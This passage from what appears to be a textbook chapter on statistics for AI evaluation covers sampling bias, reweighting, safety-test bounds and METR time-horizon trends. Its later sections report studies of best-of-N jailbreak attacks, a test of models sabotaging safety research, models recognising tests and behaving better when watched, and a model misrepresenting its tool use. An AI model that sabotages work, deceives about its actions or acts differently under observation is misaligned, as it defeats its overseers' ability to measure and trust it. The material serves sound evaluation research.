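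Meng uses the 2016 US presidential election as an example, estimating a κ of about −0.005 for people's willingness to report that they would vote for Donald Trump. At that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, but the appropriate margin is about 5 points. Meng warns that larger datasets therefore make people more confident in wrong estimates.

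*unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a statistics blog post, quotes a comment that attributes the problem to error bars that show sampling error instead of total error. But an error bar for total error requires κ, and a sample contains no direct information about κ because every unit in it was selected. Meng could calculate the correlation because the election revealed the true result. An evaluator would have to run the model on a random sample of the remaining pool, or use a plausible range from similar benchmarks where someone has done this.

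Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, produced the same effect with real conversations. They used PRISM, a dataset of 68,371 chatbot responses that the users themselves rated from 1 to 100. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear, then analyzed the samples as if they were random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true values much less than 95% of the time.

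### Reweighting by task type

*Post-stratification* divides the tasks into types, averages the scores within each type, and weights the averages by each type's share of the target use:

estimate = Σ (share of type h in the target use) × (average score on type h)

Recall the company whose programming work is 90% maintenance, while the benchmark of 500 tasks is 60% algorithm puzzles. The totals for A and B are consistent with these success rates:

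| | Puzzles | Maintenance | Benchmark mix | Company's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 300 | 200 | 500 | |
| Share of the company's work | 10% | 90% | | |
| A's success rate | 90% | 65% | 80% | 67.5% |
| B's success rate | 82% | 67% | 76% | 68.5% |

Reweighting puts B ahead by 1 point but makes the result less precise, because 90% of the weight now rests on 200 tasks. The standard error of A's score rises from 1.8 points to 3.0. If the models disagree on a fifth of the tasks of each type, the 95% interval for B's lead runs from about −5 to 7 points. After reweighting, the company has no good reason to prefer either model.

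The company's estimate of its own work may be wrong too. A scores higher overall unless maintenance makes up more than 80% of the work, in which case B does. If an evaluator reports this threshold, readers with different needs can work out which is better for them.

Reweighting does not always change a ranking. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) applied three sets of subject weights, fixed in advance, to results on the knowledge test MMLU. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 79.7% when every subject counted equally and 77.6% when 23 scientific and quantitative subjects counted double. It ranked first under all three sets, about 10 points ahead of Mixtral-8x7B. Fixing the weights in advance prevents an analyst from searching for ones that favor a particular model.

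Post-stratification assumes that the benchmark's tasks of each type are like the tasks of that type in the target use. If the builder chose unusually easy maintenance tasks, A's 65% is too high, and reweighting does not correct the error. Dividing maintenance into finer types may help, but only if the evaluator knows each type's share of the company's work. Each type will also contain fewer tasks.

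*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses difficulty as the type. It rewrites benchmark prompts in different writing styles, but some prompts yield no acceptable rewrite, which can leave too many easy questions. It then measures difficulty by the average score of all the models tested and restores the original benchmark's mix of difficulty levels. This corrects for the selection introduced by the rewriting, but not for any selection in the original benchmark.

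### Weighting individual tasks

With many features, such as subject, length and programming language, an evaluator can give each task its own weight:

w(z) = (share of the target use with features z) / (share of the benchmark with features z)

This method is called *importance weighting*. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) uses it to estimate scores for a given deployment and states two conditions for it. The first, *overlap*, is that every combination of features that occurs in the deployment also occurs in the benchmark. If a tenth of the company's requests concern Java and the benchmark has no Java tasks, the weight for Java would require division by zero. The second is that tasks with the same features have the same distribution of scores in the deployment and the benchmark. This fails if the company's requests are vaguer than the benchmark's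 and the recorded features don't capture vagueness.

An evaluator can measure how much precision the weights cost:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the company's example, each puzzle gets a weight of 0.17 and each maintenance task 2.25, which gives the 500 tasks an effective sample size of 245. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on language models that imitate consumers in market research, treats overlap as adequate when the effective sample size exceeds 10% of the sample. It estimates its weights by training a classifier to tell imitated consumers from real ones.

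An AI evaluator could use the same method, but the 10% threshold is lenient for a benchmark of 500 tasks. An effective sample size of 50 tasks would give a score like A's a standard error of almost 6 points. This effective sample size also reflects only how uneven the weights are, whereas Meng's version includes the bias from selection. A benchmark can therefore pass the overlap check even if its tasks are unrepresentative within every category.

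Weights can also make the total error worse. Meng shows that uneven weights multiply the error by

√(1 + CV²/(1 − f))

if the correlation behind it stays the same size. CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the company's example the factor is about 1.4, so the weights must reduce the correlation by at least 30% to do more good than harm.

### Estimates for small subgroups

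A model can score well overall but perform poorly on one kind of task, and an evaluation may include too few tasks of that kind to estimate its performance on them reliably. *Small-area estimation*, which survey statisticians developed for regions with few respondents, combines a subgroup's own data with information from elsewhere. Kawano and colleagues adapt it to AI evaluation and call their version *prediction-powered smoothing*.

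The first step uses a cheap prediction of the score on every task, for example from an automated grader:

estimate = average prediction on all tasks + average of (true score − prediction) on the sampled tasks

In *prediction-powered inference*, if the grader passes 75% of all responses in a subgroup but overstates the pass rate by 5 points in a random, hand-graded sample, the estimate is 70%. Kawano and colleagues use a version that also adjusts how much weight the grader's predictions get, so that useless predictions have almost no influence.

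The second step is partial pooling that pulls each subgroup's estimate towards a regression prediction instead of the overall average. The regression might predict a subgroup's score from how well earlier models did on it.

Kawano and colleagues tested the method on Microsoft's phi-4, whose answers to 9,324 questions of 34 types were already known. They repeatedly drew 10% of the questions at random, or about 27 per type, and compared the estimates with the full results.

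| Method, with earlier models' success rates as the prediction | Typical error per question type |
|---|---|
| Sample average | 8.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 7.4 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 6.1 |
| Smoothing that also groups related types | 5.9 |

The intervals contained the true value between 93% and 95% of the time. Pulling the estimates towards a common average without using predictions barely helped. The quality of the prediction also mattered. When a single earlier model's answers served as the prediction, untuned prediction-powered inference raised the typical error to about 10.5 points, higher than with no prediction.

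All of these gains concern random error in samples drawn with known probabilities. Prediction-powered inference did not fix the bias in the PRISM test where the sample had too many rejected responses. Suppose an automated grader is 9 points too generous on rejected responses and 3 points too generous on the rest, and users reject half of all responses. The right correction is 6 points. A sample in which two thirds of the responses are rejected gives 7 points, and a larger sample with the same mix would only bring the estimate closer to 7. Smoothing doesn't remove the bias either, because it starts from the biased estimates. If all the subgroups have a similar bias, the regression will have it too.

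### When part of the use is untested

No weight can represent a kind of task that the benchmark lacks. An evaluator can still calculate how much the missing part could matter. Suppose the benchmark represents 70% of the target use and A scores 80% there. Its overall accuracy is

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × (accuracy on the untested part)

Accuracy on the untested part could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so overall accuracy is between 56% and 86%. These are *bounds*, not a confidence interval, because they don't show which values in the range are likely. Using A's 95% interval for the tested part (76.5% to 83.5%) widens the range to 54% to 88%. Unlimited testing of the same 70% would only narrow it back to 56% to 86%. Testing another 25% of the use, with the same 80% accuracy, would narrow it to 76% to 81%.

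An evaluator can narrow the bounds with an explicit assumption. If A solves at least half of the untested part but does no better there than on the tested part, its overall accuracy is between 71% and 80%. Readers who doubt the assumption can use the wider range.

Bounds are less helpful for comparisons. A's 4-point lead over B on the tested 70% contributes 2.8 points to the overall difference, but the untested 30% could contribute anything from −30 to +30. Reporting the break-even point is more useful. B is better overall only if it leads by more than 9.3 points on the untested part. Someone who knows the two models and the missing tasks may be able to judge whether a lead that large is plausible.

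Kawano and colleagues also mention the possibility of predicting an untested subgroup's score from its known features. They consider it an open question when such predictions are reliable.

### Drawing tasks from a list

Random sampling deals with selection before testing starts. The evaluator makes a list, called a *sampling frame*, of every task in the target population, gives each task a known, nonzero chance of being drawn, and uses a random number generator to draw the sample.

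In random samples, κ averages zero and its magnitude is typically about 1/√N, where N is the population size. For the pool of one million tasks that is 0.001, and Meng's formula gives an error of 1.8 points, which is the ordinary standard error for 500 tasks. Even 50 random tasks would have a standard error below 6 points, and would usually give a more accurate estimate than the 500 hand-picked tasks, which have a 9-point bias.

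The chances don't have to be equal. Suppose a company's log contains 95,000 routine requests and 5,000 high-stakes ones. A simple random sample of 500 would include only about 25 high-stakes requests, so the evaluator draws 250 of each kind. A model solves 225 of the routine requests and 150 of the high-stakes ones. Each sampled request then counts for as many requests as it represents, which is one divided by its chance of being drawn:

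estimate = (225 × 380 + 150 × 20) / 100,000 = 88.5%

This is the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*. The unweighted success rate, 75%, would greatly underestimate the success rate on the company's traffic. The overall standard error is 1.8 points, compared with 1.4 for a simple random sample, but the standard error for high-stakes requests falls from about 10 points to 3. The calculation resembles importance weighting, but the weights are exact because the evaluator set the sampling probabilities.

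Evaluators who have a large benchmark can sample from it in the same way to save money. Some instead model earlier systems' results to choose a small subset, then predict a new system's full score from its results on that subset. Kawano and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which none of these methods consistently predicted the full score better than the average score on a random subset when the new system was more accurate than the earlier ones.

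### Samples from usage logs and occupational lists

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took a uniform random sample of eligible user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic. They kept each conversation up to the sampled message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used automated graders to count 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, they measured how often the same kinds of misbehavior occurred in real traffic. Across three releases between late 2025 and early 2026, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

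The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were nevertheless no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did beat that assumption for the kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages and later found 35.2. They trace their largest errors mainly to differences between the test environment and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Random sampling provided suitable conversations but could not make the test conditions realistic.

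They also measured how much accuracy is lost by using a convenience sample. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, donated by people in exchange for free access to a chatbot. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. Researchers without access to company logs can therefore learn something from public data, at least about chat.

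The ChatGPT sample still excludes business customers, users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, and all conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against traffic with the same exclusions, so the agreement is not evidence that the forecasts are accurate for the excluded users and conversations.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) builds a benchmark from about 100,000 monthly queries to a corporate AI platform. It finds that uniform random sampling preserves the mix of requests but includes many near-duplicates, while methods that maximize variety distort the mix. It therefore looks for a varied subset that is close to the traffic in prompt length, task type, service and the model queried.

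An estimate of average performance on the traffic should count near-duplicate queries as often as users send them. To avoid running repeats, an evaluator could group the near-duplicates, draw one query from each group and weight it by the group's size, but each group's score would then rest on a single query. Choosing queries to match the traffic on four features is riskier, because they may still be unusually hard or easy.

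Occupational statistics offer a list of occupations that doesn't depend on who already uses AI. To build *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it chose the predominantly digital occupations with the highest total wages, 44 in all. It counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks listed in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, were digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work.

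Published rules determined the choice of occupations, but the tasks were not randomly sampled. Every occupation has about the same number of tasks, so an analyst could reweight the results by each occupation's total wages. No weighting would correct the results if experts preferred tasks that are easy to describe or that show off their skills. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate how representative each task was. These ratings are a useful check, but they don't give a task's probability of selection.

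*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 further occupations and states that they are not a GDP-weighted sample. The added tasks take longer, with a median of 4.0 hours compared with 2.34 for GDPval's public tasks. Combining them with GDPval would cover more of the economy's occupations, but a simple average of the combined set would mix the effect of new occupations with the effect of longer tasks.

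*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader set of tasks, with over 6,000 derived from O\*NET and over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. It reports that models' success on text-based tasks that take people about 1.5 hours rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. These figures cover only work that a language model could do in text. Applying them to all work would require either bounds on models' success at the remaining work or an assumption about it.

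| Evaluation | Source of tasks | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Random draw of messages from ChatGPT logs | Temporary chats, business and programming-interface traffic, attached files |
| *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* | Selected queries from one corporate platform | Use outside that platform |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Expert-written tasks for 44 occupations | Manual work, proprietary software, tasks that need personal data or conversation with colleagues |
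| Mertens and colleagues | Tasks derived from O\*NET | Work that is not text-based |

### No list of all tasks

Many claims about AI systems have no obvious sampling frame. Nobody can list every reasoning problem or every way of asking for help with code, and two experts who tried would draw up different lists. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of its textbook on measuring AI, distinguishes generalizing to more tasks of the same kind from generalizing to an ability such as reasoning. More tasks and better estimators help only with the first. A random sample of arithmetic problems would give a good estimate of accuracy on arithmetic, but it would not show that this accuracy measures reasoning ability.

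The objection holds for broad abilities, since a company can't list all Python work, but many decisions need only a narrower claim. The company can list the Python requests that its customers sent to its coding assistant in September, draw 500 at random and report the success rate with a valid standard error. Customers then know which requests the result covers and can judge whether it applies to their own. A claim that the model is "good at Python" would need further evidence, such as similar results from other companies' logs.

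When even a narrow sampling frame is unavailable, an evaluator can limit the claim to the tasks themselves. *SQBench* (2026), a set of 220 workplace tasks for AI agents, describes its tasks as abstractions of work patterns, not a representative sample, and says that its industry results apply only within the task set. That is accurate, but buyers in those industries still have to judge how closely the tasks resemble their own.

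A narrow claim based on logs also becomes outdated quickly. Williams and colleagues warn that recent traffic may not match the use of a more capable model. People may not ask for things that current models do badly, so requests that would be common with a better model can be rare in the logs. Occupational lists can include such work before anyone delegates it to AI, but they don't record how people would phrase the requests or how often they would make them.

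## What can a safety test with few failures show?

Safety tests often find few or no failures, and what that result shows depends on the claim. "This model can give a user dangerous instructions" is an *existence claim*. One harmful answer proves it, however the tester chose the prompt. "This model gives harmful answers to fewer than one request in 1,000" is a *rate claim*. Supporting it requires a defined population of requests and a sample from that population.

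*Red teaming*, in which testers search for inputs that make a system misbehave, mostly supports claims that such inputs exist. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding an input that causes a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs. Runs without a failure can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but no number of them can rule out the existence of an input that causes one.

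### What zero failures rule out

Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test of n trials would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. This *rule of three* gives 0.3% for 1,000 trials. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that zero events do not mean zero risk, and later authors recommended reporting upper bounds for medical complications that have not yet occurred.

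The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, an exact interval for a success or failure rate, gives an upper limit of 0.37% for the same test because it allows up to a 2.5% chance of error on each side, instead of 5% on one side. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the interval's lower limit is zero whenever a test finds no failures.

Suppose the 1,000 prompts are 100 templates with 10 near-identical variants each. If the variants of a template always pass or fail together, the evaluator has only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%. If the intraclass correlation is 0.2, the design effect leaves 357 effective trials and a bound of 0.8%. A test with no failures can't show which bound is right, because the correlation can't be estimated when every score is the same. The evaluator has to estimate it from models that did fail some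 prompts, or use the more cautious bound of 3%.

Similar prompts can produce harmful answers at very different rates. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models under test. The rewording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, in one case raising it from 0.02% to 45%. Variants of a request may therefore add more information than the 3% bound allows for, and a test with one wording per request can miss much of a model's harmful behavior.

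The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 0.6%.

Even 0.3% is a weak guarantee for a popular product, because it allows up to 30,000 failures in ten million uses. Showing that the expected number is at most 10 would take about three million trials without a failure, and developers rarely run tests that large. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs per model typically produce no failure, "but zero is not a rate". By the rule of three, 2,000 runs without a failure still allow up to 15,000 failures in ten million uses.

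A test with a few failures leaves similar uncertainty. *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how chatbots adapt to a user's state, reports 13 safety failures in 360 cases, or 3.6%, with an exact 95% interval from 1.9% to 6.1%. The failures were concentrated in one model, so an interval that treats the cases as independent may be too narrow. Under one set of test conditions, models failed in 6 of 72 cases, compared with 1 of 72 for the unmodified models. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.6 to 15.7. The developers therefore don't claim that their intervention harms safety, but the data don't rule out a large harm.

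### What an attack success rate measures

Red-teamers choose prompts they expect to cause failures, so the failure rate on those prompts is usually higher than in ordinary use, by an unknown factor. It also differs from the rate under a determined attacker, who, unlike a fixed test set, can repeat a request, reword it and learn from each refusal.

In OpenAI's study of replayed ChatGPT traffic, Williams and colleagues compared forecasts based on ordinary traffic with forecasts based on prompts that had caused misbehavior in earlier models. They tested both on kinds of misbehavior whose real frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5 after a release. Among the kinds that both methods covered, the forecasts from ordinary traffic got the direction of the change right 92% of the time. The forecasts from the other prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance.

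Evaluators often summarize red teaming results as an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtained a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates support a comparison only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly.

They reexamine a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The 31% came from one answer per request. The other method generated 392 answers per request and, in effect, counted a success if any of them was harmful. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

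1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

When p is 1%, at least one of 392 attempts succeeds 98% of the time. The gap between 89% and 31% could therefore come entirely from a difference in the number of attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each request 50 times, without any attack method, to an older Llama 2 model set to give highly random answers. At least one answer was harmful for 83% of the requests. In another study, the best of 17 attack methods had scored 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, although the two studies used different graders.

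Rankings can also depend on the number of attempts. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 answers per request. A safety comparison therefore has to state how many attempts it allows. The relevant number depends partly on any limit the real product places on repeated requests.

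Graders introduce a further error. If a grader catches a share TPR of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, the measured rate is on average

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true failure rate of 50% and a grader is 80% accurate on both, but their measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the grader catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

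False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If a system truly fails 0.1% of the time and the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the measured failure rate is about 1.1%, and about ten of every eleven flagged answers are harmless. Human review of the flagged answers can remove these false alarms, but it won't find harmful answers the grader missed.

The prompts may also measure something other than safety. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests about political activities that an earlier study had treated as prohibited. They judged that answering would clearly violate the provider's policy for one request and clearly would not for two. They considered the other seven borderline.

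### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test contains more information if the evaluator estimates how close each prompt came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate for each prompt the probability p that it produces a given behavior. They convert p into a score that rises with the risk:

ψ = −log(−log p)

For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ increases at the high end. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it to estimate the score that only one prompt in 100,000 would exceed. A larger deployment would include such prompts.

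They generated large sets of prompts asking about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used small sets to forecast the probability of a harmful answer to the riskiest prompt in a larger set. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all the test and deployment sizes in their main experiment, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate but leaves out other harmful answers.

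The method assumes that test and real prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues also give no uncertainty estimates for their forecasts, although a line fitted to ten points can change considerably with a different sample.

Some failures may come from a kind of prompt that the test doesn't contain at all. If that kind makes up a share ε of all use, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the probability that it is absent from m test samples but appears in N uses as

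(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

If one kind of prompt makes up one in 100,000 uses, a test of 1,000 randomly sampled uses has a 99% chance of including no such prompts. A deployment of ten million uses would include about 100. A line fitted to the other prompts would not predict the effect of these rare ones.

Angell and colleagues address a different problem, the cost of measuring a small probability for a single prompt. Drawing 500 answers directly would usually produce no failure if the true probability were one in 10,000. They instead alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration:

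estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P_original(x) / P_altered(x)

Here k is the number of answers, and h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each of those 100 is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is then (100/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000. In the paper's tests, the method matched direct sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many answers. It requires access to the model's weights, and it can still miss a harmful answer that the altered model almost never gives.

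They also report accurate forecasts of the worst risk on unseen requests, but splitting the data at random made this test easier. They used 30% of the 7,725 rewritten requests for fitting and 70% for checking. Because each original request had 25 rewrites, nearly every request in the checking set had another version in the fitting set. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of requests used in fitting more than forecasts for new requests.

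Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, extrapolate in the number of attempts. They assume that success probabilities vary across requests according to a Beta distribution. If a share S(n) of requests has produced a harmful answer after n attempts, the forecast for N attempts is

S(N) = 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

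The parameter α, estimated from the results, describes how quickly the remaining requests succeed as attempts increase. If 40% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts each and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 76%. Feng and colleagues report an average error of 1.66 points (1.25 in their introduction) for forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The fitted values apply only to the chosen requests, attack, model and grader. The method also needs some successes. If every attempt failed, the best-fitting α would be zero, and so would the forecast for any number of attempts.

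### Deciding near a danger line

Many safety decisions compare a measured rate with a fixed limit, as in the earlier example of a 25% threshold on dangerous questions. Luettgau and colleagues criticize developers' safety frameworks, including Anthropic's as it stood in 2025, for setting such limits as single values.

Suppose a developer may release a model only if its failure rate on a defined population of requests is below 1%. The probabilities below use a uniform prior.

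| Failures | Measured rate | 95% exact interval | Probability that the true rate is above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.6% | 36% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 0% to 0.4% | Below 0.01% |
| 8 of 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.3% to 1.6% | 33% |
| 80 of 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.6% to just under 1% | 2% |
| 20 of 1,000 | 2% | 1.2% to 3.1% | 99.8% |

A test with no failures in 100 requests leaves about as much doubt as one with 8 failures in 1,000. The choice of prior matters a good deal in the first row, where the 36% falls to about 16% under the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%.

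An evaluator can classify a result as below the limit if the whole interval is below it, above the limit if the whole interval is above it, and undetermined otherwise. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make automated decisions, classifies promises in this way as kept, broken or undetermined. It classifies the promise as broken in 147 of 190 evaluations of a rule based on point estimates, with average violation rates of 29% to 48% against a promised maximum of 5%. A more cautious rule reduced the averages to between 1.5% and 2.7%, but made 51 to 165 fewer decisions per 1,000.

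What to do with an undetermined result depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let C_miss be the cost of releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards, and C_false the cost of adding safeguards to a safe one. Safeguards have the lower expected cost if the probability of danger is above

C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a danger is nine times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the cutoff is 10%, and safeguards are needed after 8 failures in 1,000. With the same result, the model can be released if the two errors are equally bad, because the cutoff is then 50%. The cutoff falls to 5% if missing a danger is 19 times as bad, and it should be far lower for a possible catastrophe. The evaluator should set the cutoff before seeing the results.

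A conventional significance test can wrongly require proof that a model is unsafe, rather than proof that it is safe. Suppose a developer must act only if the test shows a failure rate significantly above 1%. With 50 requests, that takes at least three failures. A model with a true failure rate of 2%, double the limit, would fail three or more times in only 8% of such tests, so a developer could pass by running a small test. Requiring the upper confidence bound on the failure rate to be below 1% removes this incentive, because even a test with no failures would then need about 300 requests to pass.

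Readers can apply such a rule only if the evaluator publishes the number of trials or the bound. Williams and colleagues stated in advance that their hypothesis about new kinds of misaligned behavior covered only those occurring in at least about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. Ruling out a rate that low takes about 100,000 independent conversations without the behavior, even with a perfect grader. They stated this threshold in a research paper, not in a *system card*, the report a developer publishes with a new model.

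*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether models acting as research assistants at an AI company would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. The report describes the limits of its scenarios but gives neither the total number of runs nor an upper bound on the sabotage rate. With zero failures, the 95% upper bound would be about 1% for 300 independent runs and 0.1% for 3,000. An automated grader flagged some runs, and people who reviewed a subset of these judged them all to be false alarms. That review does not show how much sabotage the grader might have missed.

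### When a model recognizes the test

All these bounds assume that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

Souly and colleagues measured how often models mentioned, without prompting, that they might be in a test. The preview of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Models that mentioned a test were not necessarily convinced they were in one, since they often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but it may have suspected one in its reasoning, which the team couldn't read. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also warns that counts of such mentions may be unreliable.

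Correcting the bound for recognition requires assuming that recognition is unrelated to the opportunity to fail. Suppose a model recognizes a share q of the runs as tests and never fails in those, but fails at rate p in the rest. The test's failure rate is then (1 − q) × p. With q at 36%, 1,000 runs without a failure would give an upper bound on p of 0.47% instead of 0.3%. But if only 5% of the runs offer a real chance of sabotage, and the model recognizes exactly those, it would pass every run although q is only 5%, and could sabotage every similar task in real use. The standard error would be zero, however many times the same test was run.

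*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that if a model's behavior depends on any cue correlated with being tested, a finite set of tests can't identify how the model behaves without that cue. The argument applies whether the model is acting strategically or has learned a quirk of test prompts.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which similar changes had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models.

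More realistic tests can reduce the problem. Souly and colleagues built a simulation of a real coding assistant. When models tried to distinguish ordinary tasks in the simulation from records of real use, the best model was right only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were unusually high. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less if equally high-stakes tasks occur in real use, because models would be just as suspicious of those. The argument fails if the model can find other evidence in real use that the situation is genuine.

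Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of recognizing a test about as rarely in replayed ChatGPT conversations as in real traffic. Replaying conversations works well for common misbehavior, but ordinary chats seldom give a model the chance to sabotage safety research. Evaluators still depend on constructed scenarios to test for that kind of failure, and the resulting bounds on the failure rate apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way there as in the scenarios.

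## What can a trend through successive models show?

Forecasts of AI progress often extend a line through the results of successive models. The best-known line comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and tracks the *50% time horizon*. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's estimates of how long the horizon takes to double range from 89 to 197 days.

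### From task lengths to a doubling time

*Time Horizon 1.1*, the version of the test that METR (2026) released in January, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They fall into about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks.

To find a task's length, METR pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where it has no usable times, it relies on estimates. Each model then attempts each task several times. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to each model's results, which can be written as

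p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's published horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, imply a β of about 0.6. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks has the same total weight as four unrelated tasks.

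The interval for each horizon comes from a bootstrap that redraws families, then tasks within families, then runs. Finally, METR fits a straight line through the models that set a record when they came out:

log h = a + b × release date

The doubling time is ln 2 / b, if the logarithm is natural.

| Step | What METR treats as random | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Timing the tasks | Nothing | The length of each task |
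| Fitting one model's curve | Whether a run succeeds | The shape of the curve |
| Interval for a horizon | Families, tasks and runs | Task lengths and the model |
| Interval for the doubling time | Families, tasks and runs | Task lengths, the models, the labs and the start date |

Redrawing tasks matters because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the earlier set of tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

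### Three doubling times

The January release compares the new tasks with the original 170.

| Series starts in | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 days (129 to 211) | 130.8 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

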